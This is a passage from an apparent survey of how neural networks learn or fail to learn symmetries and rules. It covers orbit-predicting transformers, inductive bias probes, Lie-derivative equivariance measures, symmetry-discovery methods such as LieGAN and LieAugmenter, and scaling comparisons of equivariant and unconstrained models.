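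A preference for low degree can also break a symmetry. Abbe and colleagues arranged 15 bits in a ring and trained a transformer to multiply the bits in each triple of neighbors and add up the products. Rotating the ring doesn't change this sum. The researchers withheld from training the inputs in which one particular triple was all −1. The transformer learned the correct product for the other 14 triples but a lower-degree substitute for that one, so rotating the ring could change its output. As with Perin and Deny's digits, training on complete data for the other cases didn't correct what the network learned about the incomplete one.

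Degree is not always the right measure of simplicity. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer trained to check whether 20 bits are all 1. During training, zeros appeared only among the first 15 bits, so the lowest-degree rule that fits the training data ignores the last five. Yet the transformer scored 100 percent when the zero was among the last five. The paper instead measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program in a language designed to match a transformer's operations.

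The encoding of the inputs also affects which rule a model learns. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) show in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that models with random features still find the lowest-degree rule when inputs that can take more than two values are encoded as points on a circle. When the inputs are plain integers, these models and transformers may not find it. Architecture and chance matter too. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, the training data fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads sequences step by step, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while the rule transformers learned varied with their random seeds and training settings.

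### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For one planet orbiting one star, both accounts give the same positions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics.

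A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next position of the star and planets. The data recorded their coordinates at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values.

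To find out what it had learned, they developed the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. The probe has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state of the system. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
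3. Compare the copies' predictions on other inputs. If the network extends data according to the state, inputs with similar states should receive similar predictions on every task.

For orbits, the researchers used 100 datasets to compare the transformer with a model that received the state directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

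They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1 percent of the true forces. Its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance. The details of these formulas mean little, since a formula search returns a formula even for bad predictions. The disagreement among them is better evidence that the fine-tuned transformer had no single law, especially since the model that received the true state yielded the correct law every time.

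The researchers also applied the probe to a line of two to five positions, with sequences of moves left, right or in place as input, and to the board game Othello, with games written as lists of moves. They gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples, and computed two scores, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether move sequences that lead to the same state receive the same prediction, and the second measures whether different states receive different predictions.

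| Domain | Network | Same state, same prediction | Different states, different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions | Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Line of five positions | LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Othello | Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Othello | LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Othello | Transformer without prior training | 0.708 | 0.843 |

On the line, the networks' preferred next move was always legal, and in Othello it was legal about 90 percent of the time. But prior training on Othello games didn't help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. Networks tend to group together boards that have the same legal moves, which they don't need to tell apart to predict the next move. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got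 the board wrong but the legal moves right.

### Changes that recovered the force law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbors. In the trained transformer of Vafa and colleagues, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't calculate the distances that the force law requires.

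Liu and colleagues therefore used plain coordinates. Small errors then accumulated over long forecasts, but adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. The transformer predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins, but its internal activity still fit Kepler's description better. They checked this with linear probes, which are linear formulas that estimate a known quantity from a network's internal activity. When the transformer was given 100 past positions, the probes had an R² of about 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. When it was given only the last two, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

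A standard approximation shows why two positions favor Newton. Over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply a to predict the curve. With 100 positions it can fit the ellipse instead, and this gave more accurate long forecasts. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have favored Kepler. The experiment also recovered only part of Newton's law, because every simulated star had the same mass.

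Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but changed the training objective so that the transformer also predicted each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs of each version, the average squared error in position fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. An extra target that was not constant raised the error to 2.02, although the version trained on angular momentum had a lower error than this control in only three of the five runs.

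Better forecasts brought only a modest improvement on the force test. Christou and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The original design averaged 0.337. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra loss on how its representations changed over time, averaged 0.544, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees. This result also comes from a single pretraining run.

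### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which left the network unchanged. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, versus 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network's predictions. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to estimate linearly.

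In their replication, every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a range of masses. The fine-tuning data therefore also fit more than one rule, since no example showed how the force depends on the star's mass. During fine-tuning, the network's internal activity lost information about speed and distance. The formula derived from the unchanged network contained a 1/r² term, but it also had leftover terms and lacked the product of the masses. The network had learned something about the force, but there is no evidence it had learned the whole law.

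Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the networks predicted poorly, probes on unchanged networks reached correlations of only about 0.2 with the energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, probably because the network learned the energy during fine-tuning.

Probes have the opposite weakness in that they can find information that a network doesn't use correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, built a model that stored the state of a simulated cart and pole perfectly and then added noise to its predictions of how the state changes. The probes still scored perfectly, but the model's predictions and its control of the cart got worse.

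The choice of fine-tuning task also affects whether a network can use new information in other tasks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometry tasks involving 5,075 real cities, and a recognizable world map appeared in its internal activity. Park then added 100 invented cities by fine-tuning on one task at a time. The transformer could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent when it learned them through angles, but not when it learned them through distances.

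Fine-tuning is a fair test of how a network generalizes from new data, but not of everything it has learned. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is evidence that their transformer doesn't readily apply Newton's law to new tasks, but much weaker evidence that it contained no information about the force. A fairer test would vary every quantity in the law during fine-tuning and use several tasks.

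### What selects the true rule

More training data helps only if it includes cases where the rules disagree. Repeating the 12 shared entries a million times would not favor addition over XOR, but a single entry for two odd numbers would. Competing accounts of a moral concept may likewise agree on every example in a training set. Vafa and colleagues left the pull of planets on one another out of their orbit data, so Kepler's ellipses fit every orbit. The ellipses would not fit orbits in systems with several heavy bodies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in Othello. A model trained on random games, which reach positions that skilled players avoid, passed tests of whether its representation of the board was coherent, while a model trained on championship games failed.

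Where such data are missing, a designer can constrain the network. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (*Making Transformers Logical*, 2026) repeated the task of multiplying two bits but withheld the case where both are −1 from training. Ordinary transformers scored 100 percent on the cases they had seen and 0 percent on the withheld case. The researchers then added an adjustable mask to the attention scores that favored interaction between the two relevant bits, and accuracy on the withheld case rose to 100 percent. When they put the same pattern only into the starting weights, accuracy stayed at 0 percent because training erased the pattern.

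The mask worked because the researchers already knew which bits mattered. Liu and colleagues similarly limited the transformer to two positions because they knew Newton's law needs no more. When nobody knows the rule in advance, researchers can rely only on the network's bias toward simple rules. That bias led a transformer to the right rule when the task was to check whether all 20 bits were 1, but to the wrong one when the task was to multiply two bits.

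## Methods that measure or search for symmetries

In those repairs, the researchers already knew which bits mattered, or how many positions Newton's law needs. Other methods require less knowledge. If researchers know a task's symmetry, they can measure how closely a trained network follows it. Otherwise, they can search for candidate symmetries in the network or its training data. The search has the same problem as the networks, because it relies on a limited set of examples, and a transformation can fit all of them without being a symmetry of the task.

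### The Lie derivative

The obvious measurement compares f(x) with f(gx), but the result depends on how large a transformation g is. The Lie derivative instead measures how fast the output starts to change under a very small transformation. If gₜ is a rotation by the angle t, the Lie derivative of f at x is

Lf(x) = d/dt [r(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

The factor r(gₜ)⁻¹ turns the output back, so that only violations of the symmetry remain. For an invariant task it does nothing.

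A small rotation by an angle t moves a point (x, y) in the plane to about (x − ty, y + tx), so the function f = x² + 2y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 4y(x) = 2xy. At (1, 1) the rate is 2, so f isn't invariant under rotation. At (1, 0) the rate is zero, although a quarter turn takes this point to (0, 1) and changes f from 1 to 2. The function stays constant on a circle around the origin only if the rate is zero everywhere on that circle. Similarly, a small Lie derivative on pictures of upright chairs shows that slight tilts barely change the network's output, but it is no evidence about upside-down chairs.

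In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to 410 image classifiers that other researchers had trained. They squared the Lie derivative and averaged it over images and outputs. More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Convolutional networks, which are designed to handle shifts, did no better than transformers of the same accuracy.

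A model's scale and training recipe mattered more than its architecture. For example, engineers can filter out fine detail before a convolutional network shrinks its internal images, to make the network respond more consistently to shifts. This filtering reduced the error, but by less than a larger model, more data or a better training recipe did. One of the better recipes relied heavily on blending training images together, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

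The Lie derivative of a whole network is a sum with one term per layer, so the researchers could also measure how much each layer contributes to the error. Much of the error came from aliasing, which happens when a pattern is too fine for the pixel grid and shows up as a coarser one. On a row of 10 pixels, a wave that repeats 8 times gives the same values as a wave that repeats twice. When the fine wave moves to the right, the coarse pattern moves four times as far to the left. After a shift of one whole pixel, the coarse pattern still lands where it should, so the error appears only with fractional shifts, such as half a pixel. Convolutional networks and transformers both contain steps that create such fine patterns, which helps explain why their errors are similar.

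The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images of tissue and retinas. This gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers. Moskalev and colleagues, and later Gerken and Kessel, found a similar loss of invariance in single networks on unfamiliar inputs.

### Symmetry errors in a model of atoms

For molecules and materials, the correct symmetry is certain and large rotations matter as much as small ones, so *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* averages over all orientations. The researchers rotate a structure into many orientations, turn each prediction back to the original orientation, and take the standard deviation of the results as the equivariance error. An energy has no direction, so its predictions don't need to be turned back. If a model predicts energies of 10, 10.2, 9.8 and 10 for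 four orientations of one molecule, the equivariance error is about 0.14, whatever the true energy is.

They applied this to PET, a transformer that predicts energies, forces and stresses from the positions of atoms. Shifting all the atoms together doesn't change PET's predictions because it receives only their positions relative to their neighbors, but it has to learn rotations and reflections from randomly transformed examples. After training, the median ratio of the equivariance error to the total prediction error was 10 percent for energies, 31 percent for forces and 26 percent for stresses. These ratios overstate how much the missing symmetry reduces accuracy, because the equivariance error and the remaining error add as squares. If the equivariance error is 31 percent of the total, averaging the predictions over all orientations would remove it but lower the total error by only about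 5 percent.

A second measure splits a network's output, or the activity of any hidden layer, into irreps, which are components that each transform separately under rotations in three dimensions. The order 0 component is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, such as an energy, and the order 1 component is three numbers that rotate like an arrow, such as a force. Higher orders describe finer dependence on direction. Each order has two versions, which behave differently under reflection. A correct energy contains only order 0, so any other component in a predicted energy is symmetry error, and the measure shows what kind.

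The researchers tracked this split over 2,000 passes through the training data. For about the first 20 passes, PET's outputs were almost entirely of order 0, even for forces. An order-0 force prediction keeps pointing the same way when the molecule turns. Then the force output suddenly became mostly order 1, and the parts of the energy output that were not of order 0 dropped almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes. From then on, the outputs became steadily purer.

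The hidden layers, by contrast, kept a mixture of orders, and the last layer filtered out most of what the output didn't need. When the researchers recalculated the last layer's weights with a penalty on the equivariance error, most outputs improved only modestly, so ordinary training had already made good use of that layer. The exception was the stress, which PET had started to learn late. The penalty could halve its equivariance error while reducing accuracy by less than 1 percent.

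They then gave PET targets for which its starting weights were poorly suited. One was a number that stays the same when a molecule is rotated but changes sign when it is reflected, calculated from the atom positions in a five-atom molecule. For about 120 passes through the training data, PET made no progress. Then the mirror-sensitive parts of its hidden layers became active, and the prediction error and equivariance error fell steeply. This resembles grokking, except that the network didn't fit the training examples first. PET can build such a quantity only by combining at least three directions between atoms, and the signal for doing so is very weak at the start.

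Another target was the part of a molecule's electron density that has order 8. PET never learned it and predicted values close to zero. Its equivariance error fell anyway, because a constant zero satisfies every symmetry of this kind. PET did learn the target when the researchers described the directions between atoms with functions up to order 4 or 8, but not when they stopped at order 2. A low equivariance error is therefore good evidence of a learned symmetry only if the network also predicts the target well.

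### Layers whose transformation is unknown

To measure equivariance, a researcher has to know how the output should transform. This is clear for a force, but nobody specifies how the features in a hidden layer should change when the input is rotated. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need this information. If a layer h is equivariant, then h(gx) = r(g)h(x) for some invertible, possibly unknown r(g). So h(x) and h(gx) determine each other, and their normalized mutual information, which measures how far each determines the other, must equal its maximum of 1.

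They tried the test on all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels. A Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbors in every direction, scored 1 for all quarter turns. A Sobel filter, which responds to horizontal contrast, scored 0.195 for turns of 90 and 270 degrees but 1 for a half turn. The score of 1 is correct because a half turn only reverses the sign of the filter's output. A measure that requires the output to turn without changing sign would report a large error for the half turn.

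A score below 1 rules out equivariance, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it. If a layer gives every input a distinct output, h(x) and h(gx) always determine each other, even if no consistent rule connects them. On unfiltered images, pairing each image with the wrong rotated image gave the same maximum score as the correct pairing. In large networks almost every input has a distinct output, so the test is useless for them.

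For such networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA). They make a table of how similar the layer's features are for each pair of inputs, make another for the transformed inputs, and compare the two. If the unknown r(g) only rotates or reflects the feature space, the tables match and CKA is 1. They also compare this method with a version of the Lie derivative measure on point cloud models. In both columns below, 0 means perfect equivariance.

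| Model | Lie derivative measure | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation symmetry built in | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative measure ranks the exactly equivariant model last and the untrained network first. One reason is that it used the wrong r(g) for the equivariant model's features. Another is that the untrained network hardly responds to its input, so rotating the input changes little. Neither problem affects the comparison of the 410 classifiers, because those networks were trained and a class score should stay the same when the input is transformed.

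Across six tasks, including image recognition and fluid flow prediction, augmentation raised the last layer's CKA score in most cases. It did not raise the score for colorizing grayscale images, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position. CKA can miss an equivariance in which r(g) distorts the feature space, and damage from aliasing barely changes the score.

### Reading an unknown symmetry off a network

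The measures described so far start from a known transformation of the input. LieGG, a method by Moskalev and colleagues, instead takes a trained network and solves for the transformations that leave its output unchanged.

A continuous family of transformations, such as all rotations of the plane, has a generator: a matrix h that describes its smallest steps. A step of size t moves the input x to approximately x + thx, and repeating such steps produces the whole family. If f is invariant, its value can't change along the way. By the chain rule, this means that

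∇f(x) · hx = 0 for every x,

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f changes with each coordinate. This is the Lie derivative again, as *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) points out, but with h as the unknown. The equation is linear in the entries of h, so each data point supplies one linear equation, and standard methods can solve them all together.

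Take f = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, and let h have the entries a, b in its first row and c, d in its second. The gradient is (2x, 2y), and h moves the point in the direction (ax + by, cx + dy). The condition becomes

2ax² + 2(b + c)xy + 2dy² = 0.

The data point (1, 0) gives a = 0, the point (0, 1) gives d = 0, and the point (1, 1) then gives c = −b. These three points are enough to show that the matrix is a multiple of the one with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which generates rotations.

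If all the data lie on the line y = 0, every point gives the equation 2ax² = 0. This requires a = 0 and leaves b, c and d free, so LieGG would return a three-dimensional family of supposed symmetries. The family includes rotation, but also stretching the plane in the y direction (d = 1, with the other entries zero). Stretching is included because it doesn't move any point on the line, but it changes f elsewhere. For example, doubling y moves (1, 1) to (1, 2) and raises f from 2 to 5.

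A shear with c = 1 passes the test for a different reason. It moves the point (1, 0) straight up, at right angles to the gradient, so f doesn't change at first. After a full step the point is at (1, 1) and f has doubled. Checking the equation at points along the way would have revealed this, but there were no data there. In both cases f is exactly right, and the false symmetries come entirely from the narrow sample. Photographs of upright chairs are a similarly narrow sample.

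With real networks the equations never hold exactly, so LieGG looks for the matrices h that violate them least. Moskalev and colleagues define two scores for the result. The symmetry variance measures how much the network's output still changes under the best h. It can be calculated without knowing the true symmetry. The symmetry bias measures how far h is from the true generator.

The first test of LieGG used a multilayer perceptron trained on a function of two vectors with five coordinates each, whose value stays the same when both vectors rotate together. LieGG recovered the generators of the rotations accurately, even when the network had trained on few examples. Training on more examples made the network more invariant to the rotations.

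For images, h has to be restricted, because a digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates and h would have more than 600,000 entries. The researchers considered only transformations that move pixels the way a two-by-two matrix moves points in the plane, which leaves four unknowns. On digits in all orientations, they found rotation in both a two-layer and a six-layer network, though the transformation found in the two-layer network also included some stretching and shearing. Among networks of different sizes, more accurate ones tended to have lower symmetry variance and bias, but the correlations were moderate (−0.49 and −0.31), and some equally accurate networks had learned the symmetry to quite different degrees.

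When the training data contained every orientation, the learned symmetry was close to the true one. These experiments don't cover the harder case of incomplete orbits, where the equations may have false solutions. LieGG finds only continuous families of matrices, so it can't find reflections. It also assumes that the output is invariant. In the comparison by Schlesinger and colleagues, it ranked the four point-cloud models correctly but failed to recognize an exactly equivariant model whose output rotated with the input.

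### Learning how far to transform

Other methods learn the symmetry during training and use it to improve predictions. Augerino, from *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, starts from a list of possible transformations and learns how far to apply each one. For rotation, it turns each input by a random angle between −θ and θ and averages the network's outputs. Gradient descent adjusts θ together with the weights.

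Since the training loss alone doesn't favor symmetry, Augerino adds a small reward for a wider range of rotations. As long as the extra rotations don't conflict with the labels, the loss stays flat and the reward widens the range. Once they do conflict, for instance because a turned 6 looks like a 9, the loss rises sharply and stops the widening. The exact size of the reward hardly matters because the loss is so flat before that point and so steep after it.

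Augerino learned to use all rotations on digits shown in every orientation. In a second test, pictures of two video game characters appeared within 45 degrees of upright or of upside down, and the label gave both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees, whether its starting range was too wide or too narrow. In a third test, the label was the angle of a rotated face, so any further rotation would make the label wrong. The range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree.

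Augerino looks for task symmetries, since its range of transformations stops growing when wider ones conflict with the labels. But it can detect a conflict only if the training set contains one. If the set had 6s and no 9s, nothing would stop the range from growing to a half turn, which turns a 6 into a 9. The range would also grow for chairs, but correctly, because a rotated chair is still a chair. Augerino can't distinguish these two cases, so it would choose a wide range in both because it favors wide ranges by default.

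It also uses a single range for all inputs, as *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) notes. A 0 remains a 0 at any angle, but the range that suits a 6 has to be used for it too. Someone also has to supply the list of transformations. A variant called Augerino+ searches all matrices of a given size instead, but it did badly in the experiments described below.

### Transformations that a discriminator can't detect

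*Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Walters and colleagues, 2023) introduces LieGAN, which looks for transformations that leave the dataset as a whole looking the same. A generator holds a few adjustable matrices like h above, combines them at random into a transformation g, and applies g to an example and its label. A discriminator, an ordinary neural network, learns to tell original examples from transformed ones. Training adjusts the matrices until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

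A transformation passes LieGAN's discriminator completely only if it is both a data symmetry and a task symmetry. The cards dropped on a table show every digit equally often in every orientation, so a half turn leaves the collection of pictures unchanged. But it also produces pictures that look like a 9 with the label 6, and the discriminator can learn to spot them. A half turn preserves the labels of chairs, but upside-down chairs are easy to recognize as additions. LieGAN would therefore tend to miss a true task symmetry because the data lack it.

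Yang and colleagues prove that for transformations such as rotations, the generator can match the data perfectly with the full symmetry group if the data are spread evenly along each orbit. They acknowledge that real data often aren't spread this way. Under weaker assumptions, they prove only that a partly correct group scores better than one that has nothing in common with the true group.

The identity transformation would fool any discriminator, so the training objective penalizes transformations that change an example too little. A second penalty keeps the matrices from becoming copies of one another.

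On simulated paths of two bodies orbiting each other, LieGAN found the rotation generator with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Augerino+ reached only 0.4880. LieGAN also recovered a symmetry under rotation by sevenths of a full turn in an artificial dataset. The most demanding test was to recognize the products of top quarks in two million particle collision events. The correct symmetry is the Lorentz group, which combines rotations in space with changes in the observer's velocity and has six generators. The researchers allowed LieGAN seven. Six of them approximated the correct ones, and the seventh scaled energy and momentum up or down together, which no Lorentz transformation does. Without knowing the correct symmetry, a user would have had no simple way to tell which generator to discard.

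### Learning the symmetry together with the task

*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) is designed to find task symmetries even when the data cover an orbit unevenly. It also learns generator matrices, but it replaces the discriminator with the prediction network itself. The network is trained to predict the label y for x and the transformed label r(g)y for the transformed input gx. If g isn't a symmetry of the task, these two objectives conflict and the loss rises, which pushes the generators away from g.

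Leaving the input unchanged would again satisfy both demands, so LieAugmenter penalizes transformations that barely change it. It also penalizes generators that resemble one another and, to make the result easier to read, generators with many nonzero entries.

The researchers compared the methods by using the symmetries each one found to augment the training data. In one experiment, the digits appeared in all orientations. In another, the training images were rotated within 90 degrees of upright and the test images were rotated by more than that. The third task was to predict an energy level of small molecules.

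| Augmentation | Digits, all angles (% correct) | Digits, unseen half (% correct) | Molecules (error in meV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 55.2 | 52.7 |
| True symmetry, chosen by hand | 99.1 | 99.1 | 36.5 |
| Augerino (Augerino+ for digits) | 96.9 | 57.7 | 38.3 |
| LieGAN | 98.7 | 91.6 | 43.5 |
| LieAugmenter | 99.1 | 90.8 | 37.1 |

With half the circle missing, LieAugmenter's generator stayed close to a true rotation, while LieGAN's became less accurate and varied more between runs. But LieAugmenter's average accuracy on the unseen half was slightly below LieGAN's and about eight points below that of augmentation with the true symmetry, and it varied widely over three runs. On the molecules, LieAugmenter came closest to the hand-chosen augmentation.

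Both methods worked far beyond the training range, while ordinary training on the same images did not. They could because a generator found from small rotations also determines all the large ones. This assumes that the large rotations are also symmetries of the task, which the data did not show. The assumption fails for 6 and 9, where a method that learns only a generator would infer from small tilts that a half turn preserves the digit. Augerino's learned range is useful in such cases.

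Santos-Escriche and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the best solution of their main objective contains only true symmetries of the task. One condition is that the candidate transformations turn every possible input into another possible input. Images of upright chairs don't meet this condition, because a half turn produces pictures that never occur in the data. The network can learn whatever label the augmentation assigns to those pictures without contradicting the data, so a false symmetry would not be penalized, just as on the line y = 0.

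A useful control is a task without any symmetry. The researchers used a random network to create labels that no continuous family of transformations would preserve, then ran each method several times. LieGAN and Augerino+ returned matrices full of irregular numbers. LieAugmenter returned matrices with a single large entry, in a different place each time. The disagreement between runs shows that the task had no symmetry to find, but any single run still produces a matrix that looks like a discovered symmetry.

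### Symmetries in hidden coordinates

All of these methods assume that the symmetry acts in a simple way on the coordinates of the data, but some newer ones do not. *LieDiscover* (2026) searches for explicit formulas for the symmetries of differential equations, such as the heat and wave equations. In *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2024), Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues train a network to translate the data into new coordinates, then look for simple symmetries there.

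Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, go further and use the symmetry to recover the data's original arrangement. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in a collection in the same way. Shifting the original picture is still a symmetry of the collection, but in the shuffled data the shift is a large, unknown matrix. A method that finds this matrix can work out which pixels were neighbors, because a small shift moves each pixel's content to the pixel next to it.

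Their model learns the shift matrices along with a filter that reads off the picture's brightness at each hidden position. It has no labels, so it can find only data symmetries. Three terms in the training objective guide it:

- The statistics of the output should stay the same when the output shifts by one step.
- The values at different positions should share as little information as possible, which favors a sharp picture over a blurred one.
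- The output as a whole should carry a lot of information, which rules out a blank picture.

On shuffled digits of 15 by 15 pixels, the recovered pictures had a correlation of 0.995 with the originals, compared with 0.790 for the best competing method. For 27 by 27 pixels, the correlations were 0.947 and 0.702. The method still reached 0.944 on the smaller images after the researchers split every pixel into eight bits and shuffled all the bits. They also applied it to recordings from 110 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns in six orientations. Without access to the orientations, the model arranged the recordings around a circle in nearly the right order. The correlation between the true and recovered angles was 0.851, compared with 0.551 for the best competing method.

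Efe and Ozakin also compared their method with LieGAN on simulated signals of 15 measurements each. When the shifts were exact in the measured data, both methods found the symmetry almost perfectly. In a real recording, the signal shifts before it is measured, so the symmetry may hold only approximately in the measurements. When the simulation worked this way, the similarity between the generator LieGAN found and the true one fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, while for Efe and Ozakin's method it stayed at about 0.99.

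The method needs the terms that guard against trivial answers. Without the second term, the similarity to the true generator dropped from 0.96 to about zero on both kinds of simulated signal. Removing the third term ruined the recovered signal for one kind but improved it for the other, so its weight must be chosen carefully.

The digits had a shift symmetry partly because the researchers had cropped each image at a random position. Efe and Ozakin warn that if real data only partly have the assumed symmetry, the model may distort the signal to fit it. The symmetry in the output would then come from the method rather than the data.

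## Built-in symmetry compared with learned symmetry

Researchers can also judge indirectly how well a network has learned a symmetry, by training an unconstrained network and an equivariant one on the same task and comparing their errors. If the unconstrained network does as well, it has learned the symmetry well enough for that task, though perhaps not exactly. Small violations barely change the average error, as the measurements on PET, the transformer for atoms, showed.

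If the equivariant network does better, the reason is less clear, because the two networks usually differ in more than symmetry. Many of these comparisons also use data augmentation, so they test whether a network can learn a symmetry from transformed examples, not whether it can discover one without them.

### Rigid bodies

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects fall and collide, a task with an exact symmetry. Each network receives the surfaces of 3 to 10 objects, divided into triangles, at two moments and predicts where every corner will be a moment later. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with an otherwise similar one that is equivariant to all these changes.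 Both ignore the order of the triangles, for example, and move each object as a rigid whole.

One experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant transformer performed much better than the ordinary one, but data augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of passes through the data. When each example was used only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still performed better.

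In another experiment, data were practically unlimited and the training budget ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For both transformers, the lowest achievable loss followed a power law,

L = F/C^γ,

where C is the number of operations and F and γ are constants. The exponent γ was 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the true exponents may be equal. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half as large at every budget.

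With an exponent of 0.268, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as many operations. An ordinary transformer could therefore make up for the missing symmetry with roughly 13 times the computation. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Graphics processors ran the equivariant transformer's many small steps inefficiently, and two networks with the same theoretical count could differ tenfold in training time, which would cancel most of the saving.

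### Forces between atoms

When two networks have the same exponent, the weaker one needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's computation to match it at any scale, but when the exponents differ, that multiple keeps growing with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found different exponents for networks that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

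They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Exponent | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learned from data | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, using ordinary vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
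| eSEN | Built in, using irreps of order 2 and above | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

If these trends continued, the unconstrained network would need a 700-fold increase in computation to match each tenfold increase in eSEN's. The equivariant networks also had better exponents when the researchers measured training time in hours, which accounts for these networks' slower operations.

Augmentation did not change the exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network on 1 percent of the data for 100 passes, it overfit without augmentation. With augmentation, its exponent returned to about 0.14, so rotated copies were only as good as fresh data. Adding a loss term for five rotated copies of each molecule also left the exponent unchanged and took six times as much training compute. Averaging the trained network's predictions over several rotations reduced the error only by a constant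 factor.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the network to discover, especially at large scale. They cannot fully explain the size of the effect. One theory links the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data, but rotational symmetry removes only three of the roughly 3n dimensions needed to describe a molecule of n atoms.

The table also suggests that symmetry is only part of the explanation. The last three networks are all equivariant, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The smallest improvement is between the first two rows, where rotational symmetry is introduced. Larger gains come with more detailed descriptions of angles and directions. Raising the maximum order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although eSEN has rotational symmetry at both settings. The experiment shows that some equivariant designs scale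 much better than this unconstrained one, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of symmetry.

### Unconstrained models that keep up

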